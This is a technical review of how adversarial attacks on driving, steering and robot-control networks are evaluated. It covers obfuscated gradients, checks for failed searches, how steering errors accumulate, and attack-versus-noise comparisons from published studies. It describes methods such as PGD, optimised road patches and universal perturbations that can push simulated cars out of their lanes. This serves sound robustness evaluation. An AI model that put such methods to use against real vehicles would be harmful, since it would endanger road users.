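*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers, all claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven owed their results to gradients that were useless for an attack. Repaired attacks defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partly. The paper divides such gradients into three kinds, and a driving model can have any of them even if nobody meant to build a defence.

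*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. Rounding an image to whole numbers causes them because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Cropping or resizing in a separate image library also causes them, by breaking the chain of derivatives. Athalye and colleagues run the real preprocessing forwards and replace it with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation leaves the image unchanged, since a rounded image is nearly the same as the original. For resizing, it would be a differentiable resizing routine. The software should carry the unrounded perturbation from step to step, or rounding will erase any step smaller than half a pixel level.

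*Stochastic gradients* come from models that contain randomness, such as injected noise or sampled outputs, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. Expectation over transformation addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long chains of computation. A steering model can have a simpler version of this problem if its last layer squeezes the output into the range from −1 to 1. On a sharp bend, the output is near one of these limits, where the slope is almost zero. The tester can avoid this by taking the gradient of the value before it is squeezed.

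Even with a good gradient, a test can also produce a false pass if the search is too short or always starts from the same point. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which suggested that the attack had reached its limit. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That evaluation used only 1,000 images, so chance may account for a point or two of the difference, but running more steps from one starting point still doesn't replace trying more starting points.

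### Reinforcement learning and false robustness

Zou and colleagues found a case where the training method made the gradient unreliable. They trained some image classifiers with ordinary supervised learning and others with reinforcement learning, in which the network outputs a label and gets a reward if it is correct. The table gives the accuracy of one six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under different attacks.

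| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| L2 PGD, ε = 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| APGD-CE, a PGD variant that adapts its step size | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images made to fool the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

Every attack in the table except L2 PGD removed nearly all of the second network's advantage, so a tester who ran only L2 PGD would have called that network robust. Zou and colleagues trace the difference to how the gradients behaved during L2 PGD. On the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the second network, the similarity fell as low as −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before, and the gradients were about a sixth as long as the supervised network's.

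The reported accuracies indicate that L2 PGD failed to find successful perturbations within its budget. These images have 3,072 values, so a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74. All the perturbations that cut the accuracy to 15.8% therefore also fit an L2 budget of 2.0, at which L2 PGD left the accuracy at 69.1%. If both runs used the same network and test images, L2 PGD failed to find an existing successful perturbation for more than half of the images.

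Reinforcement learning alone therefore gave this network hardly any real robustness, and Zou and colleagues conclude that it hides the harmful perturbations without removing them. They are more hopeful about combining it with training on attacked images. A network trained with this combination kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, against 19.6% for a supervised network also trained on attacked images. Square Attack uses no gradients, so spoiled gradients alone can't explain the gain. However, reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the data and supervised learning for 100, so longer training on attacked images may explain part of the gain.

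Those tests covered only image classifiers, so a driving model refined by reinforcement learning may not have the same fault. Its tester still has a good reason to run more than one attack.

### Checks and their expected outcomes

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack on a classifier is failing. The table contains these signs, adapted to a steering output, and three more that follow from the arguments above. The comparisons should be frame by frame, because an average may not reveal that the search failed on some frames.

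| Check | Expected outcome | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM at a very small budget | Deviation close to ε‖g‖₁ | Wrong gradient, wrong pixel scale, or rounding |
| Rising budgets | Deviation grows until the output reaches a limit | Budget not applied, or search too short |
| Budget of the full pixel range | A push to the right reaches at least the rightmost output on any recorded frame | Search stuck |
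| PGD against FGSM | PGD at least as strong | Poor step size, too few steps |
| Gradient-directed against random sign noise | Gradient-directed much stronger, even than the best of many draws | Useless gradient or wrong objective |
| PGD against gradient-free search | Gradient-free search no stronger | Useless gradient |
| More restarts, more steps | Best deviation hardly changes | Search not finished |
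| Attack on one frame against universal perturbation | Attack on one frame at least as strong | Wrong objective, or search too short |

The full-range check replaces the rule that an attack on a classifier should always succeed with an unlimited budget. With ε = 255 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbation can turn any frame into any other, including the one with the sharpest right-hand bend, so some perturbation must produce the model's output for that bend.

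Checking whether the error grows with the budget is easy and often reveals problems. Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, attacked a steering network with both FGSM and PGD. At ε = 0.01, the mean squared error was 0.214 under FGSM and 4.763 under PGD, so PGD was much stronger, as it should be. But raising ε to 3, a budget 300 times as large, increased the PGD error only to 5.853. Either the output had almost reached its limit at the smaller budget or ε did not control the size of the PGD perturbation. The paper does not give the pixel scale, the step size or the number of steps, so a reader can't tell which. On a 0–1 scale, a budget of 3 is three times the whole pixel range, while on a 0–255 scale, 0.01 is a hundredth of one level.

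Adding an attention mechanism, which weights some parts of the image more than others, roughly halved the error under PGD. Nadella and colleagues' main claim is that this shows greater robustness, but the error could also have fallen because PGD searched less effectively on the network with attention. A gradient-free search on both networks could have distinguished between these explanations.

Results need not match exactly across restarts to show which model is weaker. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using three random starts per image raised the success rates of PGD but did not change the ranking of the models. A claim that no perturbation moves the steering past a threshold needs more evidence, because one further restart could refute it. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*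 (2023) tested convergence by comparing 100 steps with 1,000 and one start with several, and accuracy hardly changed.

If a check fails, the measured deviation is too small and the tester has to repair the search, but a search that passes every check may still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had shown none of the five warning signs. Under ordinary PGD, a classifier was 70.3% accurate with this defence and 65.4% accurate without it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 noise draws, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 62.7%. The noise had made the network slightly easier to attack, but it had also weakened ordinary PGD, which made the network look more robust. They recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but warn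 that even this may not catch every case.

Randomness can also make a perturbation look stronger than it is. If a model's output varies from run to run, the largest deviation across many restarts may partly reflect a lucky draw. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* points out that even a clean image will fail if the tester runs it often enough. To guard against this, the tester can save the perturbation that produced the largest deviation, rerun it with fresh random draws, and run the clean image the same number of times.

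## Measuring the effect from single frames to driving

A test on recorded images measures one deviation per frame. How far these deviations would move a vehicle depends on their direction, their order, and how well the model corrects the drift. Most reported figures leave out at least one of these factors.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What the tester computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
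| Mean absolute deviation | Average size of the change in output | Direction, order, and a rare large error |
| Mean squared error | Average squared difference from the human's or the clean output | Direction and order |
| Share of frames past a threshold | Number of large deviations divided by number of frames | How large they were and whether they came in a row |
| Planned-path error | Average distance between planned and recorded positions | What lies in the gap between the two paths |
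| Lane departure | Whether the car left its lane | Near misses, and how far out it went |
| Collision rate | Share of runs with a collision | Dangerous driving that happened to hit nothing |
| Driving score | Route completion combined with penalties | Which part of the score changed |

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives an example of how planned-path error can fail to reflect driving outcomes. A plan to merge left and a plan to merge right can be equally far from the recorded path, yet one of them may run into a car in the next lane.

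Their main driving score comes from the CARLA simulator. It multiplies the share of each route completed, R, by a penalty factor for infractions, P, and averages over N routes:

$$DS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i.$$

When a driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor, a car that finishes its route with a factor of 0.6 scores the same as one that stops after 60% of the route without an infraction. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) use a score with more parts. Each frame's score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, multiplied by penalties for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. They average the frame scores and multiply the result by route completion. If a collision sets one frame in 200 to zero, the average falls by at most half a percentage point, so most of the score lost in a crash has to come from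 the part of the route the car fails to complete. Their adversary is the surrounding traffic, so a tester who uses this score for a pixel test should keep the traffic settings the same in the clean and perturbed runs.

A mean can also hide one dangerous frame. Wu and colleagues reported a mean absolute deviation of 0.0020 for random noise at ε = 1, over 800 attacks. Nothing suggests that one large error produced this figure, but the mean alone can't rule it out. If 799 deviations were 0.001 and one was 0.8, or two fifths of the full steering range, the mean would still be 0.0020. The mean squared deviation would reveal the large error, because it would be 200 times as large as for 800 equal deviations of 0.002. The share of frames past a threshold of 0.3 would be only 0.125%. Reporting the largest deviation along with the mean takes no extra runs.

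The effect of a single frame depends on how long its output controls the car. At 20 frames per second, each output lasts 50 milliseconds, which is too short for the steering to turn far. Geng and colleagues ran their closed loop at two steps per second, so one bad plan could steer the car for half a second.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reports a case of this kind in the CARLA simulator. Two steering networks had similar average errors on recorded driving. One completed most of its trials, but the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A plot of the second network's steering shows a brief, large error in a turn, which had little effect on its average error.

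### How errors add up without feedback

A simple vehicle model shows why direction and order matter so much. Suppose a car travels at constant speed and covers a distance Δs per frame. In frame i, the perturbation adds an error e_i to the curvature of the car's path, which is 1/r, the same quantity that NVIDIA's 2016 network outputs. The error turns the car by e_iΔs, and the car then keeps moving sideways in every later frame because it is pointing the wrong way. For small angles, the sideways shift after n frames is

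$$y_n = \Delta s^2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (n-i+1)\,e_i.$$

An error in the first frame counts n times and an error in the last frame counts once. If every error equals e, the shift is

$$\Delta s^2\, e\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{\Delta s^2\, e\, n^2}{2}.$$

If the errors have size e but independent random signs, the average shift is zero and only the squared terms survive. The root mean square shift is

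$$\Delta s^2\, e\,\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}} \approx \frac{\Delta s^2\, e\, n^{1.5}}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives (√3/2)√n, so a steady error moves the car about 0.87√n times as far as random errors of the same size.

At 20 metres per second and 20 frames per second, Δs is one metre, and 40 frames take two seconds. The table shows this car under five error patterns, each with a mean absolute curvature error of 0.001 per metre. On a straight road, a steady error of that size would make the car follow a curve with a radius of one kilometre.

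| Error over 40 frames | Sideways shift after two seconds |
|---|---|
| Alternating left and right | 0.02 m |
| Random sign in each frame | 0.15 m (root mean square) |
| Steady | 0.82 m |
| 0.008 in the first five frames, then zero | 1.52 m |
| Zero, then 0.008 in the last five frames | 0.12 m |

The last two patterns have the same mean, the same squared error and the same number of frames past any threshold, but the early burst moves the car nearly 13 times as far by the end of the two seconds. The late burst still leaves the car pointing 2.3 degrees off course.

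*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats a car on a highway as out of its lane once it has moved more than 0.735 m sideways. The steady error moves the car past that point in frame 38, after 1.9 seconds. The typical shift under random errors reaches it after 117 frames, or nearly six seconds.

These factors multiply the difference in effect on each frame. If an attack moves the steering 239 times as far as noise does on average, and always in the same direction, it would move this car about 1,300 times as far in 40 frames. This figure assumes new random noise in every frame. A fixed noise pattern can push the steering the same way for as long as the gradient stays similar. The shift it causes then also grows with n², and the factor falls back towards 239.

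Frame rate matters for the same reason. If the car covers the same 40 metres at 40 frames per second instead of 20, a steady error moves it as far as before, while independent errors of the same size move it about 71% as far. A noise result at one frame rate may therefore not hold at another.

### What feedback changes

Without feedback, both kinds of error would eventually take any car off the road. On a real drive, the next image shows the car away from the lane centre and the model steers back. Suppose its correction to the curvature is

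$$-\left(\frac{y}{\ell^2} + \frac{2\theta}{\ell}\right),$$

where y is the sideways shift, θ is the heading error in radians and ℓ is 20 metres. This brings the car back smoothly without overshooting. A steady error of 0.001 now moves the car until the correction cancels it, at eℓ² = 0.40 m. After 40 frames the shift is about 0.24 m instead of 0.82 m. Random errors of the same size cause a typical shift of about 0.04 m instead of 0.15 m. In proportion, feedback has reduced both by about the same amount, but under the steady error the car stays to one side of the lane, while under noise it wanders slightly around the centre.

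Once errors exceed the largest correction the model makes, feedback helps much more against random noise than against errors that all push the same way. Suppose the model never corrects by more than 0.003 and every error has size 0.004. If the errors all push the same way, at least 0.001 of each remains after correction, so the car drifts at least 0.82 m in two seconds and keeps drifting. If their directions are random, the typical shift is only about 0.18 m, because the errors mostly cancel before a large correction is needed.

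An attacker who recomputes the gradient for every frame can keep pushing the car in one direction as the view changes. That would explain why the attack at ε = 1 took Wu and colleagues' simulated car off the road within seconds, while random noise of the same size hardly affected it. The model's steering corrections may also weaken as the car moves away from its lane, because the model has usually had less training on views from there.

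Codevilla and colleagues expected accumulated error to predict driving quality, reasoning that independent noise makes a car oscillate slightly while a steady bias eventually crashes it. They summed speed-weighted steering errors over consecutive frames, but this predicted success no better than the plain absolute error. One reason may be that their sum tracks the car's heading, whereas its position depends on a second sum over the headings.

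The lack of feedback in the recordings is probably the bigger reason. Images taken from the human driver's path can reveal a bias, but not whether the model would have corrected it. Other results from Codevilla and colleagues support this. With one forward-facing camera, the correlation between squared steering error and driving success had a magnitude of 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when they added two cameras turned 30 degrees to the sides, which provided views like those from a car pointing off course.

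### Scoring a run in which the model corrects itself

Feedback also complicates measurements taken while the car is moving, because the steering reflects both the error and its correction. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and searched for the lines that disturbed a driving model most. They guided the search with three measures and ran 600 simulations per measure in each scenario. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

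| Measure guiding the search | Right turn | Straight road | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance from the clean run's path | 24.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Absolute difference from the clean run's steering | 95.2% | 7.5% | 0% |

The signed sum did badly on the straight road because the model steered back after a successful attack turned the car. The two steering changes cancelled in the sum even though the car had left its lane. In the left turn, a successful attack also changed the throttle, which the steering sum doesn't include. The zeros for the left turn refer only to collisions, but with the absolute difference as the guide, 99.8% of left-turn runs put the car in the opposite lane.

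These percentages don't show which measures describe danger better. The 600 runs are not independent, because a search that has found one effective pattern tries many similar ones. The absolute difference also counts a strong correction as further deviation. It is a good guide for finding attacks, but the car's position is a better measure of what happened to it.

Even the car's position has to be compared with a reference run, because a simulated car can take a different path each time without any perturbation. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the error of a clean run from that of the perturbed run at each time step. It perturbs text instructions rather than images, but its scoring method would work for either. The paper notes that an average over the whole run understates an attack whose effect comes late, while a single time step can overstate the effect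 because of brief noise. An attack therefore counts as successful only if the excess error, averaged over some unbroken stretch of at least a set number of steps, exceeds a threshold.

Subtracting the clean run's error from the perturbed run's error can miss a change in the car's position. If the clean run is half a metre left of the reference path and the perturbed run is half a metre right of it, the excess error is zero, although the two positions are a metre apart. Recording signed positions avoids this. Several clean runs with different seeds would also show how much of the excess error could be due to chance.

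### Lane centring under a road patch

One of the better-documented cases of a perturbation acting on a controlled car involves OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its neural network finds the lane lines and predicts a path, a planner combines them into a desired path, and a controller steers along it. In *WIP*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the LGSVL driving simulator and placed a patch resembling dirt on the road, its pattern optimised to push the car out of its lane.

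The car moved more than a metre sideways, enough to enter the opposite lane, and returned to its own lane after passing the patch. When the attack could alter 30% or 50% of the patch's pixels, the car left its lane. With 10%, it stayed in its lane but drove less steadily.

Liang and colleagues also traced how the error reached the steering. OpenPilot's confidence in both lane lines dropped at around 30 metres, when the car was still ten metres short of the patch and had not begun to deviate. The planner weights the lane lines by confidence to handle uncertain ones, so it relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had also corrupted and which bent to the left.

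In the follow-up study, Jiao and colleagues ran the simulated car at a reference speed of 20 metres per second. They tested patches at three positions, with between 25% and 100% of the patch open to change. The largest sideways deviation ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 m, enough to cross the lane-departure line in every case.

These figures suggest that feedback limited the damage without preventing it. Jiao and colleagues cite the patch attack as able to push a car out of its lane within one second. In the simple vehicle model, that takes a steady curvature error of about 0.0037 per metre. Over the 96-metre length of one of their patches, the same error would move a car without feedback about 17 metres sideways. The comparison is rough because the push may vary along the patch, but a maximum of 1.2 metres is far below 17.

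Jiao and colleagues also tested OpenPilot on recorded highway images, using a model of the car's motion to shift each image to the view from the car's new position. The car deviated by more than 1.5 m. This method includes feedback because the shifted images show the network the car's drift, but they only approximate the real view. The road also differed from the one in the simulator, so the gap between 1.5 m and the simulator results can't be attributed to the method alone.

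The defence estimates how uncertain the lane lines are, steers more cautiously and brakes when confidence is low. In the simulator, it reduced the deviation to between 0.1 and 0.4 m, which kept the car in its lane. Some of the benefit may come from braking, since a slower car has more frames to correct itself over the same stretch of road.

Neither study measured random noise of equal size on the same patch, so their results don't give a ratio between the effects of gradient-directed perturbations and random noise. The patch is a physical change to part of the road and much more visible than a change of a few pixel levels, so an attack at ε = 1 should not be expected to cause the same deviations.

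### Do per-frame scores predict driving?

In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) tested four lane detectors with OpenPilot's steering controller and the same kind of road patch in 100 one-second scenarios. They compared per-frame accuracy (the share of lane-line points within 20 pixels of the true line) with the car's largest distance from the lane centre over 20 frames.

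| Detector, under attack | Accuracy | Largest deviation | Correlation of deviation with accuracy | Correlation with single-frame simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.68 | 0.48 m | −0.13 | 0.96 |
| UltraFast | 0.60 | 0.58 m | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.59 | 0.38 m | −0.27 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | 0.51 | 0.72 m | 0.08 | 0.95 |

SCNN was the most robust detector by accuracy, but PolyLaneNet kept the car closer to the centre. Accuracy weights distant and near points equally, although near points matter more for steering.

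A smaller deviation is better, so a useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with deviation. Without an attack, the correlations were between −0.57 and −0.65, but Sato and Chen take them as evidence that accuracy misleads. Their interpretation makes sense only if they reversed the sign of the deviation first, which the paper doesn't state. The sign matters less under attack, where the correlations are weak either way.

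The last column refers to a measure proposed by Sato and Chen that needs less computation than the full simulation. They let the detector steer for a single frame, make the car follow the true lane centre for the next few frames, and record the largest deviation. The measure agreed very closely with the full simulation under attack, but without an attack the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. Sato and Chen explain that attack errors keep pushing the car in one direction, while an undisturbed car overshoots to both sides of the centre. This is the difference between steady and random errors in the vehicle model.

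However, the agreement under attack results partly from how the frames were collected. For those scenarios, Sato and Chen took each frame from the simulated path of the attacked car, so the frames already reflected the drift that the measure was supposed to predict. The result doesn't show that recorded images of an undisturbed drive would be enough to predict that drift.

For whole driving models, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks and compared their errors on recordings with their success in reaching a destination. The correlation with success had an absolute value of 0.61 for absolute steering error and 0.65 for the share of frames in which steering was put in the wrong class (left, straight or right). Before computing each figure, they dropped the half of the models that did worst on that measure. This tends to weaken correlations, and the figures for different measures may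 come from different sets of models. Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with longer routes and more kinds of infraction and found even weaker agreement. Giving extra weight to frames on which the model's own predictions varied most improved the agreement by more than 13%.

*DriveE2E* (2025) tested five driving models in both open and closed loop, in varied and difficult traffic. AD-MLP had the largest path error in the open-loop tests and also drove worst in the closed-loop tests. The paper concludes that open-loop scores keep some value when the scenes are hard enough, but that closed-loop tests remain essential. AD-MLP's last place in both tests is limited evidence about how well open-loop scores rank the other four models.

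Codevilla, Aich and their colleagues compared different models on clean images, while Sato and Chen computed correlations across scenarios for one detector at a time. None of these studies directly measured whether a perturbation that doubles a model's error also makes that model drive worse. Measuring that would require applying the same perturbations to one model in both single-frame and driving tests.

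### Removing the image

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, by He, Lu and colleagues (2026), comes close to such a test. They damaged or removed the camera image given to Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with three billion weights, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The model receives one front-facing image and a text prompt that contains the car's current motion and its history over the past three seconds. Such a model may predict a reasonable path from the text alone. Noise in the image would then hardly change its error, and a tester could conclude that the model is robust when it is barely using the image.

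The open-loop test used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured the average path error one, two and three seconds ahead. The closed-loop test, NeuroNCAP, ran the car through simulated collision scenarios 30 times each and scored its safety, with higher scores being better.

| Image given to the model | Path error, open-loop | Safety score, closed-loop | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
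| Clean | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Replaced by Gaussian noise | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% |
| Removed | 0.333 m (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% |
| 90% downsampling | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0% |
| Internal image blocks shuffled ("Block-8") | 0.325 m (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% |

Without any image, the model's open-loop path error rose by only 2.2 centimetres, so an open-loop noise test would be a very weak test of its vision. The closed-loop test was more sensitive. In one scenario with a stationary car ahead, the model slowed down with the image but drove on without it.

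The closed-loop figures call for some caution. The model collided in about three quarters of the runs with a clean image, so its collision rate had limited room to rise, and the rate even fell when noise replaced the image. He and colleagues suggest that the higher score with shuffled blocks may reflect more cautious driving, but they report no error bars, so it may also be chance. If chance can move the score by 8%, it could also explain the 5.4% drop under noise, but it is a much less likely explanation for the 31.5% drop.

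He and colleagues infer from the difference in results between a noise image and no image that having a visual channel matters more than its detailed content. But neither condition contains any information about the road. The difference may come from the unfamiliar format of an input without an image, in which case it would not show how the model uses vision. An image from another drive would be a useful third control, because it keeps the format and the look of a road scene but contains the wrong information about the road.

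A tester can run these controls before any noise test and report the effect of noise alongside that of removing the camera input. If noise raises the path error by 2 centimetres and removal raises it by 2.2, the model has lost nearly all the benefit of the camera, even though a 2-centimetre increase looks small. The comparison should also include how much the model's output changes from its own clean output, because path error alone understated how much noise changed Alpamayo R1's plans.

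A model may drive almost as well on ordinary roads without the camera image and still turn sharply in response to a gradient-directed perturbation. Removing the image shows how much useful information the model gets from it, whereas the perturbation can exploit any effect the pixels have on the output. Testers therefore have to run the gradient-directed test even when removing the image has little effect.

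## Checking a result against comparisons on other controllers

Wu and colleagues' ratio of 239 between the effects of an attack and of noise is for one steering network. Most other studies that ran both on a controller counted lost games, failed tasks or metres of path error rather than the change in output. These measures can make the gap between noise and attack look much smaller. Suppose an attack moves a robot's output 200 times as far as noise does, and the deviation needed to make a task fail ranges from 0.1 to 10,000 times the deviation noise causes, with equally many tasks in each factor of ten. Noise then makes 20% of the tasks fail and the attack 66%, only 3.3 times as many.

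### A network that plays Pong

In 2017, Kos and Song made one of the earliest comparisons, on a network that plays Pong from 42 × 42-pixel greyscale frames. Noise drawn from 0 to β did little harm up to β = 0.02 but severely damaged the network's play at 0.05 and above. They tested FGSM at ε = 0.001 and 0.005, and it was already effective at 0.001. The noise therefore had to be 20 to 50 times as large as the FGSM perturbation to do serious harm.

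With 1,764 inputs, cancellation limits FGSM's advantage over random sign noise to a factor of about 53. The range of 20 to 50 is probably close to this only by coincidence, because Kos and Song didn't use sign noise. In a linear model with gradient entries of equal size, the random part of their noise would match the attack only at a β of about 180 times ε. But at β = 0.05 their noise also brightens every pixel by 0.025 on average, so the network may have played badly because the frames were brighter rather than noisier. Adding 0.025 to every pixel without noise would test this.

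Kos and Song also varied the timing of the attack, keeping ε at 0.001. Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the others clean did not work particularly well. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. They also tried perturbing frames only at crucial moments, when the network's estimate of its future reward on the clean frame was above 1.4. This was much more effective than perturbing only every tenth frame, although the number of perturbed frames per episode was similar (about 120, compared with 125).

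These comparisons didn't include noise on the attack schedules, so the results don't show whether good timing helps an attack more than it helps noise. A tester who attacks a driving model only in sharp bends should add noise in the same bends. If the attack reuses each perturbation for ten frames, the noise should keep each pattern for ten frames too.

### Planners that use several cameras

*RobustE2E* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested two planners on nuScenes recordings from six cameras. UniAD links modules for tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy (where other road users will be) and planning. ST-P3 has one module each for perception, prediction and planning. The table shows the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, with the increase over clean images in brackets. The noise row combines Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

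| Condition | UniAD | ST-P3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.08 m | 1.58 m |
| Noise | 1.30 m (+20%) | 4.07 m (+157%) |
| FGSM | 2.05 m (+89%) | 1.58 m (0%) |
| L∞ PGD | 2.33 m (+115%) | 3.37 m (+112%) |
| Module-Wise Attack | 2.68 m (+148%) | 5.46 m (+245%) |

The Module-Wise Attack changes the signals between modules as well as the images, so it has no counterpart among camera faults.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that natural corruptions threaten these planners much less than attacks do. This is true of UniAD, but noise damaged ST-P3's plans more than any attack confined to the images. ST-P3's collision rate was also higher under noise (4.12%) than under L∞ PGD (1.15%).

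The two planners therefore compare very differently under PGD and noise. PGD slightly more than doubled the error of each, while noise raised UniAD's error by a fifth and ST-P3's by more than one and a half times. Jiang and colleagues credit UniAD's linked tasks with making it more robust, but the relative increases in error under L∞ PGD don't support that.

None of this contradicts the cancellation argument, because the noise and the attacks were not matched in size. The noise had five severity levels, while every attack had a budget of 0.2 on an unstated pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.2 is 51 intensity levels. If they run from 0 to 255, it is a fifth of one level, and if they were divided by a standard deviation of 0.225, it is about 11 levels. Jiang and colleagues describe their perturbed images as visually imperceptible, which makes 51 levels unlikely but doesn't show which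 of the other two scales they used.

The FGSM result for ST-P3 looks like a fault in the test or the table. The perception score was 38.11% both on clean images and under FGSM, and the path error changed by only two millimetres. L∞ PGD with the same budget cut the perception score to 8.32%. A step in the gradient's direction should have changed the perception score at least slightly, so the perturbation may never have reached the network.

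Jiang and colleagues also rank PGD with an L2 limit as the weakest attack, but they gave it the same budget of 0.2. An L2 norm of 0.2, spread over a camera image with millions of values, changes each value by about a ten-thousandth, so the ranking mostly reflects the budgets.

Several of the same researchers tried to correct this in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which converted an L∞ budget of 0.2 into an L1 budget of 240 and an L2 budget of 288,000. The two numbers appear to be swapped. Changing each of the 1.44 million pixels in one nuScenes image by 0.2 gives an L1 norm of 288,000 and an L2 norm of 240, so an L2 attack using the published budget would have practically no limit. Even in the right order, the budgets account for only one colour channel of one camera.

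Jiang and colleagues also tested ST-P3 in the CARLA simulator. They computed universal perturbations on nuScenes recordings and added them to the images from four simulated cameras. Over six runs, the average driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5, and the car left its lane, collided and failed to finish routes. They conclude that a driving system amplifies the weaknesses of its model.

Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the drive with random noise of the same size. ST-P3 needs this control because ordinary noise had raised its path error more than PGD did, so part of the drop in driving score could come from any strong pattern on the images. The real-car test, in which FGSM at 0.01 pushed a small robot car left or right, had no random control either. A consistent push in a chosen direction is harder to attribute to noise, but they report it only as video frames.

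### Robot controllers

In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give one of the clearest comparisons on a large model. They attacked OpenVLA, the vision-language-action model for robot arms that Yan and colleagues tested with unmatched noise. They used the simulated benchmark LIBERO, which has four groups of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the runs on clean images.

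| Budget (L∞) | Failures under uniform noise | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.3% | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 25.2% | 90.7% |
| 8/255 | 23.9% | 100% |

With 2,000 runs per condition, chance alone can easily produce a difference of one or two percentage points, so the noise had no detectable effect at any budget. Dividing the extra failures under attack by the extra failures under noise gives ratios of 21, 41 and 178, but these mean little because the true effect of the noise could be zero at every budget.

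The attack used PGD to move the output of the model's image encoder away from its value on the clean image, without access to the language model that chooses the actions. An attack aimed directly at the actions might do more harm. The attack also used few steps, with two at 2/255, four at 4/255 and eight at 8/255. At 4/255, a fifth step raised the failure rate from 90.7% to 99.6%, so four steps had not found the strongest perturbation, and the 39.2% failure rate at 2/255 is probably too low as well.

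The noise and the attack had the same nominal limit, but uniform noise has a smaller L2 norm than an attack that uses its full budget. The printed update rule also clips each step of the attack but not the total change. If the software followed this rule literally, four steps from a random start could change a pixel by up to 8/255 under a limit of 4/255. The main finding would still hold, because noise at 8/255 also had no visible effect. In the table on step counts, the noise row for 4/255 mistakenly repeats the figures for 2/255.

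*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) compares an optimised patch with one of Gaussian noise on three robot models in the same benchmark. The patch is visible and measures 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of a typical 224 × 224 input. The table averages the failure rates over the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
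|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (one camera) | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (two cameras) | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 (two cameras) | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

The optimised patch added between 3.5 and 6.6 times as many failures as the random one, but the two patches matched only in area. Half the values of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lie below 0, the darkest possible pixel value, and about a sixth lie above 1, the brightest. After clipping, the random patch would therefore be very dark, with scattered bright points. Any patch also hides part of the scene, and testing a plain grey patch would show how many failures that causes. Scrambling the pixels of the optimised patch would give a random control with the same pixel values.

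Xu and colleagues suggest that extra cameras may make a model more robust, but acknowledge that the models they compared differ in other ways. The one-camera model also degraded most under random patches, which is consistent with their suggestion.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap in robot controllers that predict future camera images as well as actions. Uniform noise with an L∞ limit of about 8/255 raised the failure rate from 1.9% to 29.0% on one controller and from 1.6% to 24.8% on another. A gradient-based attack under the same limit raised the rates to 50.8% and 47.2%, so it caused only about twice as many extra failures as the noise.

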